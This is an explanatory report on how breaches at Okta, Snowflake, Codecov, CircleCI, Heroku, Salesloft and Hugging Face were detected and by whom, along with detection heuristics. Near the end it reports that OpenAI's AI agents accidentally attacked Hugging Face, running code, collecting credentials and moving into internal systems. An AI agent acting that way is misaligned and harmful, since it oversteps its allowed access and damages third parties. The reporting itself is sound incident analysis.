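Okta's security team began investigating on 29 September, the day of 1Password's report. It suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing, much as Microsoft at first blamed its customers' devices. It met with 1Password's team on four successive days. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, later told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that when BeyondTrust reported its own attack, Okta again didn't think Okta's systems were the cause.

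Maiffret thought Okta did not at first consider it plausible that it might be the source of the breach. He also thought its annual user conference, held from 3 to 5 October, had slowed the response. He may be right, but Okta's own explanation is more specific, and the problem it describes would have hindered even a team with no other work.

Okta's support system logged file access differently depending on how a user opened the file. Opening it from within a support case created a log event tied to that file, while opening it from the general "Files" tab created a different type of event with a different record number. Okta's staff checked who had opened the customers' cases and then the logs linked to those cases. The intruder had used the Files tab, so the downloads did not appear in the staff's search. Bradbury acknowledges that Okta missed the downloads for 14 days while actively investigating.

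On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta's security team an IP address that the intruder had used, so the team could search for that address instead of a type of event. The search led them on 16 October to a service account with activity they hadn't seen before. They disabled the account and ended its sessions on 17 October, copied the files the intruder had opened, and revoked the Okta session tokens inside the HAR files. On 19 October Okta told every customer with a registered security contact whether it had been affected, and it published an advisory the next day.

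It's unclear why this search didn't happen before 13 October. BeyondTrust had seen the Malaysian address on 2 October, and 1Password had found a suspicious address in its preliminary investigation. Both attacks took place in tenants that Okta hosts, so Okta could presumably have looked up the addresses itself and checked them against the support system's logs. 1Password's address might not have matched, because the intruder changed addresses often (Okta later published 23, mostly belonging to commercial services that hide a user's location), but BeyondTrust's apparently did. Neither company explains the delay, and BeyondTrust's timeline doesn't mention handing over an address on 13 October.

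Okta confirmed the breach to BeyondTrust on 19 October, 17 days after BeyondTrust reported it. Okta took 14 days to find the service account and spent the other three, a delay that still matters to a customer under attack, working out which files and customers were involved.

Each company had information the other lacked. BeyondTrust had the IP address and was convinced that Okta was at fault, but it couldn't see the service account or the other victims. Okta could see both, but only once it had an effective way to search. Unlike the State Department, BeyondTrust correctly blamed its provider on the second day, but it then needed two weeks to convince Okta.

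### Was Cloudflare first?

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published the sharpest criticism. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reported that the company discovered an attack on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and that it contacted Okta first. The intruder had taken a token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket and compromised two employee accounts in Cloudflare's Okta tenant.

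The claim is consistent with Okta's timeline, but Cloudflare did not discover the breach of Okta before Okta knew of it. By 18 October, Okta had received reports from three other customers, found the service account and disabled it. Cloudflare may well have been first to notice the attack on its own tenant, since according to the timeline, Okta's security team identified Cloudflare as the fifth and last target on 19 October. That entry does not mention a call from Cloudflare, although the timeline lists the earlier customers' reports.

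A stolen token still worked on 18 October, the day after Okta shut off the account and revoked tokens, probably because of a delay in the support system's logs. On 18 October, Okta noticed that the logs it had examined were missing the final hours of the intruder's access. When it searched again, it found more downloaded files, and it revoked the tokens in those only on 19 October. Okta doesn't explicitly say that Cloudflare's file was among them, but it identified Cloudflare as a target on the same day, and a token from this second batch would have stayed valid long enough for the attack.

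This would also explain why Cloudflare and Okta disagree about when the intruder's access ended. Cloudflare wrote that the intruder had access to Okta's support system until at least 18 October, while Okta gives 17 October. The attack on Cloudflare shows that a token was still usable on the 18th, but not that the intruder was still inside the support system. Cloudflare published its post two weeks before Okta's full timeline, and may have inferred the later date from the attack on its own tenant. Okta's date is more likely to be right, though only Okta has the logs that would confirm it.

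Whichever date is correct, the intruder kept access to the support system for about two weeks after BeyondTrust's report. If Cloudflare's file was in the last batch, a quicker search by Okta would have prevented the attack on Cloudflare. The timing also gives two dates for the end of access, because the intruder lost the service account on 17 October but could still use tokens from the last batch until 19 October.

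### Four credentials that Cloudflare left in place

In its October post, Cloudflare said its response team had moved quickly to identify the complete scope of the compromise and contain it. A month later, an intruder was in Cloudflare's internal systems, using credentials taken in the Okta breach.

Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare had meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials exposed in the Okta breach. It missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which holds its internal wiki, bug database and source code. One account had administrator rights in the bug database, another gave access to the source code system, and the third gave access to an AWS environment that had no access to customer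 data.

The intruder began testing these credentials on 14 November and got into the wiki and the bug database the next day. Over the following week, the intruder looked for information on passwords, remote access and the management of Cloudflare's global network, and opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug tickets. Some of the tickets concerned Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a second way in.

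On 22 November the intruder installed a remote-control tool on the Atlassian server. Over the next day, the intruder viewed 120 collections of source code and copied 76 of them to the server. Cloudflare could not tell whether these copies left its systems, and decided to act as though they had.

Cloudflare's security team received its first alert at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added a service account to a group of administrators. The team disabled that account within 35 minutes and ended all access the next day. The intruder had been reading internal pages for more than a week before the alert. 1Password had likewise noticed a request for an administrator list, and BeyondTrust's intruder had tried to create an account. In each case, the attempt to gain more control was much more conspicuous than reading.

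The intrusion weakens Cloudflare's October claim. By detecting the breach early, Cloudflare learned that someone had used a stolen token in its Okta tenant, but not which of its other exposed credentials still worked, and its own review got four of them wrong. The intruder could exploit that mistake without further access to Okta. By November, Okta had disabled the service account and revoked the tokens, so the matter could easily have seemed closed.

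Cloudflare then replaced over 5,000 credentials, including those it had failed to replace in October. It also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and restarted every machine in its global network. It found no sign that the intruder had reached customer databases or its AI models. CrowdStrike, a security firm that Cloudflare hired, made its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a government, but it has not published its evidence.

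### A download that was too large

Okta also underestimated the breach at first. In the company's 20 October advisory, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Bradbury (2023) wrote that the breach had not affected the Okta environments or support tickets of customers Okta had not contacted. Two weeks later, the company put the number of affected customers at 134.

On 29 November, Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. The only exceptions were customers in two environments for US government work, which use a separate system. The support system for Auth0, another Okta product, was not involved, but other reports that the intruder opened contained some contact details of Auth0 customers. For 99.6% of the users on the main list, the only contact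 details were a name and an email address. These aren't enough to break into anything, but many of the users were Okta administrators, and the list was useful for choosing phishing targets.

Okta discovered the loss by repeating the intruder's steps. Its staff had already recreated the report during the first investigation, but with filters that limited the results. In November they reviewed this work and compared the file sizes for the first time. The intruder's file, whose size had been in the logs from the start, was larger than theirs. When they removed the filters, the new file came much closer to the logged size.

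The intruder ran that report on 28 September, the day before 1Password noticed anything. Even a perfect response to the first customer's alert would have come too late to prevent this theft, which affected nearly every Okta customer. The download left no trace in any tenant, so no customer could have detected it.

### Companies with something to protect

All four companies had reasons to present themselves well, so their accounts are most reliable where a company admits something to its own disadvantage or where two companies with opposed interests agree. Okta's timeline is strong evidence on both counts. Okta opened its first advisory by saying that its security team had identified the intrusion, and didn't mention any customer's report. By 3 November, it had published a list of three customer reports that came before its own discovery, and had admitted that it missed the downloads for 14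 days. Its dates for the 1Password and BeyondTrust reports match those the two customers had already given.

Cloudflare's account of November deserves similar credit. It could have blamed Okta again, but said plainly that the four credentials were its own failure.

The companies' descriptions of how they detected the attacks call for more caution. BeyondTrust credits Identity Security Insights, a product it sells, and detection rules written by its own staff. It then lists the alerts that the product's other customers would have received and offers a free trial. It calls its response immediate but doesn't say which alert came first or how quickly someone acted on it. The product may have worked as described, but the account doesn't show how much it contributed compared with the staff or the strict login rules that blocked the intruder's first attempt.

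Cloudflare also names several of its own products, but as the tools it used to check and contain the attack. It doesn't identify the alert that revealed the attack. 1Password's blog post, *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023), credits the company's systems and policies with identifying the attack. The company's incident report gives a less flattering account, in which an employee noticed an unexpected email from Okta.

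BeyondTrust's later marketing is less reliable than its first account. In a December 2023 post, BeyondTrust said it was the first to detect the breach and report it to Okta, and that the breach took place between 28 September and 1 October. Okta's timeline and 1Password's report both put 1Password's detection three days before BeyondTrust's. The post's dates for the breach also contradict BeyondTrust's own account, since its administrator uploaded the stolen HAR file on 2 October. BeyondTrust can fairly claim to be the first customer known to have told Okta that Okta was the source, and to have supplied the IP address that exposed the service account.

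An outside firm checked Okta's final account, but the public can see little of that review. Todd McKinnon, Okta's chief executive, told investors that a forensics firm was reviewing the findings and that Okta would share the report with customers and the public, according to Refinitiv's *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call* (2023). The firm, Stroz Friedberg, found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already established. Okta announced this result and said the report was available to customers and partners, but it did not mention a public release.

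Okta also sent its November disclosure to the US securities regulator. Board Cybersecurity's *2023-11-29 Okta, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2023) shows that Okta "furnished" the disclosure rather than filing it, so one of the laws that make companies liable for misleading statements in their filings does not apply to it. This is normal for such announcements and is no sign of dishonesty, but the disclosure carries less legal weight than a reader of a regulatory document might assume.

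The most useful missing account is the fourth customer's. The intruder took over a session there too, but Okta's timeline shows only that Okta warned the customer on 18 October. If the customer had noticed nothing, its account could explain whether it lacked the logs, ignored an alert, or faced an intruder who had become more careful. Companies have little reason to write publicly about attacks they missed, so the public accounts probably make customers look better at detection than they are.

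## Investigators' reports and company filings: the Snowflake thefts of 2024

In the spring of 2024, criminals copied data from the accounts of more than 100 companies that used Snowflake to store and analyse it. Investigators found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant (2024), a security firm owned by Google, traced every case it worked on to a customer's stolen credentials. Although the criminals got in through customers' accounts, the thefts give some idea of who notices a large theft when every customer has a detailed log. On the public evidence, the first warnings came from outsiders.

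### Old passwords and no second factor

The thieves logged in with usernames and passwords collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from a computer and sends them to criminals, who use or sell them. The infected computers belonged to customers or their contractors, not to Snowflake.

Mandiant found that the raided accounts shared three weaknesses, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The accounts did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The stolen passwords still worked, although some had been stolen in November 2020. The customers also had not restricted logins to trusted network addresses. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have kept the thieves out.

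At least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had credentials already known to be exposed, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). Anyone who followed the trade in stolen passwords, including Snowflake, could in principle have found most of these accounts before the thieves used them.

The belief that Snowflake itself had been breached began with reports in late May 2024 claiming that an intruder had reached its production environment, the systems that run the service. Snowflake denied this on 30 May. It did admit that the intruder had used a former employee's personal credentials to access a demo account. Like the customers' accounts, the demo account lacked MFA. Snowflake said the account held no sensitive data and was not connected to its production or corporate systems.

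On 2 June Snowflake and two firms helping it investigate, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, said in a joint statement that they had found no evidence that a flaw, a misconfiguration or a breach of Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts. On 9 July Snowflake said the completed investigations confirmed this. A lack of evidence is weaker than proof, especially when it is reported by firms working with the company under suspicion. But Mandiant also explained how the theft happened in each of its cases, and US prosecutors, who had no reason to protect Snowflake, later described the same method.

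### Who learned of the thefts, and when

The known dates are these:

| Party | Earliest known access to its data | When it learned | How it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First victim that Mandiant identified (unnamed) | Not public | April 2024 | A warning from outside |
| AT&T | 14 April | 19 April | A criminal's claim |
| Live Nation (Ticketmaster) | Not public | 20 May | Not public |
| Snowflake | No breach found | 23 May | Probably from Mandiant, which contacted it on 22 May |

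Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Threat Report June 2024* (2024) says investigators discovered the campaign in April, when they traced database records offered for sale to one customer's Snowflake account. Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft* reports that the customer called in specialists only after someone had alerted it (UNC5537 is Mandiant's name for the group behind the campaign).

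In May, Mandiant received further intelligence pointing to a wider campaign. On 22 May it "immediately contacted Snowflake" and began to warn possible victims, according to a Mandiant report quoted in CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*. Snowflake says it first became aware of the malicious activity on 23 May, and it disclosed the attacks on 30 May. By 10 June, Mandiant had notified roughly 165 organisations that their data might have been stolen, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024).

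About a month passed between the first traced records and Mandiant's message to Snowflake. A single customer's stolen password may have looked like that customer's own problem. It isn't clear whether Mandiant or the victim told Snowflake about the first case in April. If either did, Snowflake had a report weeks before 23 May, its stated date, and that was only the day it recognised the thefts as a campaign.

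The thefts may also have started earlier than Mandiant thought. Its report put the first attacks in mid-April, but *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department now says the group was active from February to October 2024. If the thefts began in February, they went on for about two months before anyone is known to have noticed.

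Sources also differ on the number of victims. In June 2024, 165 organisations had received a warning, and Mandiant put the number of customer tenants that the group had actually entered at "over 100". Some press reports blurred this distinction from the start. SecurityWeek, for example, described about 165 organisations as affected. Prosecutors now say the group compromised 165 customers, though The Hacker News noticed that their announcement also gives a figure of "over 150". Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the time, so on any of these counts the group reached fewer than 2% of them.

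### What AT&T and Live Nation disclosed

AT&T told the US securities regulator on 12 July 2024 that on 19 April it had "learned that a threat actor claimed" to have copied its call logs. Its investigators later found that the thieves had copied files between 14 and 25 April, according to the text of the filing published by Board Cybersecurity (2024). AT&T therefore learned of the theft from a criminal's claim five days after the copying began, and the copying continued for another six days.

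The company's press release is less precise. In it, AT&T (2024) wrote that in April it "learned that customer data was illegally downloaded", which a reader could take to mean that its own staff had spotted the download. Board Cybersecurity, which catalogues such filings, lists 19 April as the "Detected Date". A count of customer detections based on that field would wrongly include AT&T.

AT&T hasn't explained why the theft continued after 19 April. It may have needed those days to find the account, since a criminal's claim doesn't necessarily reveal where the data came from. Once AT&T found the account, it could cut off the thieves' access without outside help, because the fault lay in how it protected its own account. The State Department had to wait for Microsoft to cut off the intruders in its case.

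The stolen files held records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers over six months of 2022. Krebs on Security (2024) put the number of people at roughly 110 million and reported that AT&T admitted only a username and password protected the database. The public learned of the theft almost three months after AT&T did. *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the Justice Department had approved the delay on national security grounds. AT&T knew of a theft more than a month before Snowflake says it knew of any, and an early private warning to Snowflake might have helped other customers. AT&T has not said publicly whether it gave one.

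Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, disclosed much less. Live Nation's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 31 May, says the company "identified unauthorized activity" in a cloud database run by a third party on 20 May, and that a criminal offered the alleged data for sale on 27 May. The company did not name Snowflake, say when the intruder had access or explain how it had identified the activity. It could have learned of it from an alert in its own logs, a ransom demand or a call from an investigator.

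AT&T knew 34 days before Snowflake says it did, and Live Nation knew three days before. AT&T did not detect the theft by itself, and Live Nation's date doesn't show whether it did. The unnamed first victim that Mandiant describes did not detect its theft by itself either, but that company could be AT&T, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate cases.

Criminals who want money have to reveal what they stole. The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026), and it advertised victims' data on forums and Telegram. A group like Storm-0558, which wanted to keep reading mail, has good reason to stay hidden. If the Snowflake thieves had been spies, AT&T might not have learned of the theft in April.

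### What a customer's logs would have shown

Every Snowflake account includes a database of its own history, the security firm Mitiga (2024) explained as the thefts were coming to light. The database records all queries and login attempts, and by default it goes back a year. Snowflake's customers had this record from the start, whereas the State Department had needed a premium licence for its mailbox log.

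On 17 June, Mandiant published a guide to searching these records, based partly on what it had found in victims' accounts. A customer that looked might have seen several signs:

- A password login came from an unexpected place. Datadog Security Labs points out that if a company's staff work from home, their logins should come from home internet connections.
- An unfamiliar program opened the data. In one of Mandiant's cases, the thief explored the account with DBeaver, a database tool, ran more precise queries with a Java program, and then took the data out with SnowSQL, Snowflake's own command-line program.
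- The thief checked permissions. Before several of the thefts, Mandiant found a large number of queries asking what particular users could open.
- One account suddenly read many more tables than usual. Most users need only a few, but a thief who doesn't know where the valuable data is has to look everywhere.
- The same queries came back day after day. Mandiant saw the attacker run several thousand duplicates across three separate days.

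The log also records the places, which Snowflake calls stages, where a thief prepared data for copying. A stage can point to storage outside the customer's account. If the thief deletes a stage, the customer may be unable to recover it but can still see when it existed and which address it pointed to.

Backup jobs copy large amounts of data, much as thieves do, and an automated account may run so many queries that a thief's go unnoticed. Mandiant therefore suggests dividing each day's number of different queries by the account's own average and multiplying by 100. Suppose an employee normally runs 20 different queries a day and a backup job runs 5,000. If a thief uses the employee's account to run 400 in one day, the raw count still ranks the backup job first, but with averages taken over a year's records, the employee's account scores close to 2,000 that day and the backup job stays near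 100.

Some of Mandiant's searches work only after a warning. The search for repeated queries, for example, starts from network addresses that the customer already knows to be bad. Mandiant and Snowflake also concluded that the byte counts in the logs were not entirely accurate, and Mandiant advised investigators not to use them when telling a client how much data it had lost. Okta discovered its larger loss by comparing file sizes, but a Snowflake customer could not safely have relied on a similar check.

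Mandiant wrote its guide after it knew what the thieves had done, so the signs look more obvious in it than they were at the time. The jump in the number of tables read is probably the most useful sign, because a customer can watch for it without having heard of this group. The customer would still have had to write the rule in advance and follow up the alert, as State had done. On 3 June, more than five weeks after the thieves had finished copying AT&T's files, the US agency CISA passed on Snowflake's advice that customers search their accounts for unusual activity, in *Snowflake Recommends Customers Take Steps to Prevent Unauthorized Access* (2024).

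### What only Snowflake could compare

A single customer might see one odd login, but Snowflake could have seen the same login in the accounts of dozens of unrelated companies.

The thieves left traces that Snowflake could compare across accounts. The Stack reports Mandiant's finding that they often came in through Snowflake's web page or SnowSQL on computers running Windows Server 2022, and that they explored accounts with a custom tool, which Mandiant named Frostbite. Many legitimate customers also use Windows Server, so that detail alone proves little. But if the same tool or network address first appears in many unrelated accounts within a few weeks, each time after a login with only a password, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

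Once Snowflake knew of the campaign, it sent customers a list of network addresses and characteristics of the thieves' programs so that they could search their own logs, according to the security firm Hunters. This is good evidence that the provider's view across tenants helped the investigation, but weaker evidence that Snowflake should have found the thieves by itself, because searching for an address is easy once somebody has identified it as bad. Okta, too, found its intruder soon after BeyondTrust supplied an address. Without a known address, Snowflake would have had to distinguish the thieves from consultants who work for several customers and from people who share a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

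Even so, Mandiant recognised the campaign before Snowflake did, using intelligence it had gathered without Snowflake's help. This seems to me the more serious criticism of Snowflake, because no customer could have recognised the campaign in its place. Snowflake's public statements don't explain what comparisons it ran across tenants before 22 May, or why they didn't reveal the campaign.

### The dispute over responsibility

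Snowflake's statements drew attention to its customers' settings. The joint statement described a campaign against users with "single-factor authentication" and told all customers to enforce MFA and limit the addresses people could log in from. Some of the press took a similar view, including Computer Weekly, whose *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* described the victims as organisations that had failed to secure their credentials properly.

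US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Snowflake's chief executive on 16 July, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), to ask why the company had not detected the breaches in time to prevent the thefts and why it had not enforced MFA. They also faulted the customers, writing that old passwords, missing firewalls and missing MFA "seemingly reflect gross negligence".

The case against the customers is strong, because they chose how to protect their accounts and many held data about millions of people behind a password that was years old. But the timing of Snowflake's announcements weakens its defence. It told customers on 2 June to enforce MFA on all accounts, but it announced a policy that let administrators require MFA for every user in an account only on 9 July. Before then, customers could have enforced MFA through a separate login service, as Snowflake did with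 Okta for its own systems. That takes more work than switching on a setting, and only Snowflake could make MFA the default for all customers.

Snowflake tightened its login requirements in stages. For accounts created from October 2024, it turned on MFA by default for human users, though not for the service accounts that programs use. It also raised the minimum length of new passwords from 8 characters to 14 and stopped users from reusing any of their last five. In December 2024, Snowflake announced that by November 2025 it would block password-only logins.

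Snowflake did not keep to that date for everyone. When The Hacker News checked Snowflake's documentation on 6 August 2026, the last phase was due to reach accounts at different times between August and October 2026. Trial accounts and "reader" accounts are exempt. So for some customers, the weakness that the thieves exploited in 2024 was due to remain for more than two years after the thefts became public.

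### Accounts written with lawsuits in view

On 13 June 2024, three days after Mandiant's report, consumers filed a class action against Snowflake in Montana. Many more followed, some also against the customers that had lost the data. The plaintiffs allege that Snowflake failed to take reasonable measures to protect personal information, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Snowflake's annual report. Anything that Snowflake or a customer wrote about the thefts could become evidence in these cases.

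Snowflake repeated that it had found no evidence of a "vulnerability, misconfiguration, or breach" of its platform. This addressed the claim that hackers had broken into Snowflake, but not the senators' questions about why it had failed to notice the thieves and had not required MFA. AT&T and Live Nation each referred to a "third-party" cloud service, which somewhat distances the customer from the fault even when the stolen password was its own.

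The filings are still good evidence for dates, since they carry more legal weight than the disclosure that Okta furnished. AT&T's date is also credible because the company gained nothing by admitting that it first heard of the theft from a criminal's claim. Live Nation didn't say how it found the activity, and we can't conclude anything from the omission. A company under threat of a lawsuit might keep quiet about an embarrassing discovery, or its lawyers might simply have kept the filing short.

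These documents don't include any customer that caught the thieves early. Mandiant dealt with companies that had asked for help or whose data or credentials had turned up in criminal hands. A customer that saw a strange login and changed the password within the hour had nothing to report to investors, and perhaps nobody else to tell. The public evidence on Snowflake therefore probably understates how often customers noticed intrusions, whereas the posts about Okta are biased toward overstating it.

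The criminal case provides an account that neither Snowflake nor its customers wrote. Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty in Seattle on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The court plans to sentence him on 27 October. His co-defendant, John Binns, was still outside US custody in early August. A third man, the former soldier Cameron Wagenius, admitted guilt in a related case a year earlier, and prosecutors also link him to the Snowflake thefts, The Hacker News reported.

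Moucka's guilty plea supports Mandiant's explanation of how the thieves got in but adds almost nothing about who noticed them. It also means there will be no trial at which his victims' staff might have been asked about this. The Justice Department has not named Snowflake. The civil cases may reveal more. In October 2025 the court in Montana refused to dismiss the claims, and the two sides are now in discovery, when each can demand the other's documents. Snowflake's internal records could show whether it received a report before 22 May 2024 and what its own monitoring had detected by then.

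## Other incidents and survey figures: how often a customer notices first

In both the Microsoft and Okta breaches, a customer raised the alarm before the provider knew anyone had broken in. Both breaches are well known partly for that reason, so they can't show how often this happens. Other companies have published enough about their own breaches to establish, or at least narrow down, who noticed first. There are also two large yearly surveys, one on how victims learn of intrusions and the other on how often a supplier is involved.

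### A failed checksum and a misused token

Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. In 2021 its customers ran a script called the Bash Uploader on the machines where they built their software, which often held passwords and keys for other services. An intruder found a key to Codecov's cloud storage in a software package Codecov had published, and used the key to alter the script so that it also collected those secrets. Codecov (2021) dates the start of the tampering to 31 January.

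Two months later, on 1 April, a customer calculated the script's checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It did not match the checksum published on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). The customer emailed Codecov, which says it repaired the script immediately. Codecov therefore confirmed the report on the day it arrived, whereas Microsoft took ten days to do the same in 2023.

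Codecov could act so fast because the mismatch was almost proof of tampering by itself. The customer needed no audit log or baseline. The check worked because the intruder had changed the script but not the correct checksum, which was stored elsewhere. Anyone who used the script could have run the same check at any time in those two months. Codecov later confirmed that the customer had followed a method from its documentation, but admitted in its post-mortem that the documentation was incomplete.

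A customer noticed the Codecov breach first largely because Codecov did little monitoring. Codecov now has an alert for any change to the script, which would probably have exposed the tampering on the first day. It also said after the breach that it would build a dedicated security team.

CircleCI automatically builds and tests its customers' software, and stores the keys this requires. CircleCI (2023) traced its breach to malware that infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022. The malware stole a session token, which let the intruder into CircleCI's production systems. On 22 December the intruder copied customers' keys and tokens. These were encrypted, but the intruder had also taken the encryption keys from a running program.

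On 29 December a customer told CircleCI about suspicious use of its GitHub token. CircleCI learned the next day that someone had stolen the token. On 31 December, before it knew whether anyone else was affected, it started replacing every customer's GitHub token. At the same stage of its own breach, Okta still suspected its customer's devices. By 4 January CircleCI knew how the intruder had got in and how far they had got.

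The alert came a week too late to prevent the theft, but it could still limit what the thief did with the stolen keys. CircleCI could not see whether the thief had used them on other companies' services. Only the customers and those services could check, and fewer than five customers had reported such use by the time CircleCI published its findings. CircleCI has since opened its audit logs to all customers, including those on free plans.

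Outsiders did not know at first that a customer had alerted CircleCI to the breach. On 5 January, the day after CircleCI warned its customers, Gergely (2023) guessed in *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* that CircleCI's own team had found the problem on 2 or 3 January. The guess was sensible but wrong. If CircleCI had not mentioned the customer's report, the breach might well have been recorded as one that the provider caught.

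Customers' records can be misleading too. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives 4 January as the date the incident was "first detected", but that is the day CircleCI announced it. The ministry had noticed nothing before the announcement, and then took about four weeks to complete the repair. Board Cybersecurity's entry for AT&T has the same flaw.

The best-known case of a customer exposing its supplier's breach is older and involved software that customers ran on their own networks. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye was investigating a break-in at its own company when it found that intruders had hidden a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. SolarWinds had been distributing those updates for months without noticing. FireEye usually gets the credit, but the US Justice Department had seen odd traffic from its own SolarWinds server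 about six months earlier without working out the cause.

### Stolen tokens at GitHub and Salesforce

A company that is effectively a third party may notice a breach before the provider or its customers do. Heroku runs applications for other businesses. On 7 April 2022 an intruder got into one of its databases and downloaded tokens that gave access to its customers' GitHub accounts. GitHub's security team noticed because the suspicious activity was on GitHub, and it alerted Heroku, whose own team had missed it.

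GitHub would have seen the same activity even if it had never bought anything from Heroku, though it did run a few small sites there, so one could call this a customer detection. Gergely, who spoke to people at GitHub, reports that it turned those sites off and told its staff to stop using Heroku's products. Heroku did not learn until 16 May that the intruder had downloaded data from a second database 39 days earlier, on the same day as the first.

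It is harder to establish who noticed the Drift thefts of August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, a marketing tool made by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* (2025), intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens used for these connections. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. SC Media (2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

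Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The compromised provider was Salesloft, which worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft said in an alert that day that it had detected a security issue, but it said little more until Google described the campaign on 26 August (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*).

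Salesloft may have found the thefts by itself, but Okta's first advisory also gave the impression that Okta had found its own breach, because it left out its customers' reports. The Salesloft case is best left undecided without an account of what the company saw on or before 20 August.

Cloudflare launched its response on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the thefts (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruders had finished copying its data six days earlier. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare's researchers saw the first signs on 9 August, when the intruders tested one of its tokens, but the researchers almost certainly found those signs afterwards, while going back through the logs.

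Cloudflare detected the 2023 intrusion into its Okta tenant without such help. The Drift intruders were probably harder to notice because they only read data, through a connection that normally handled Salesforce records.

The attackers deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and one of the attackers' programs appeared in them as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A customer that kept a list of the programs using its Drift connection, much as State had done for its mailboxes, could have been alerted when this one appeared.

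The software company Elastic (2025) received no warning that the thefts affected it, but it investigated after the public disclosure of 26 August because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that one email account had been exposed through a separate Drift connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for that email connection. A customer that relied only on the warnings it received could have missed this kind of loss.

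Salesloft has since improved its logging "to better detect and prevent threats" (Salesloft, 2025). This suggests that weaker logging was part of the reason the intruders could prepare for months.

### Breaches that the provider caught

Providers do find some of their own breaches. In January 2024 Microsoft detected that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, had got into its corporate systems the previous November and read some senior managers' email. In December 2024 BeyondTrust, which as a customer of Okta had worked hard to convince Okta of its breach the year before, warned the US Treasury that an intruder had stolen one of BeyondTrust's keys and used it to reach Treasury computers.

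Hugging Face, a site where many organisations store AI models and datasets, also detected its own breach. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws and run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses a language model to help sort its security alerts and that it detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

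On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Its later reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, so detection would have come about four days after the first of them. Hugging Face also said on 16 July that it had changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Perhaps a warning had gone unread over the weekend, though the company doesn't say so.

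The intruder was a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, but neither company knew this when Hugging Face published its disclosure. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the sequence of events, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems, and while investigating it found some Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

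Hugging Face ran the systems and its own monitoring raised the alarm, so this is not a case of a customer detecting its provider's breach. OpenAI identified the intruder four days after the public disclosure. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July and contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face released later that month, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in praising AI as a defence, but OpenAI's timeline fits Hugging Face's claim to have noticed first.

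Hugging Face's customers first heard of the breach from the company, which advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

### What the yearly surveys count

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the break-ins the company investigated in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker told them 44% of the time.

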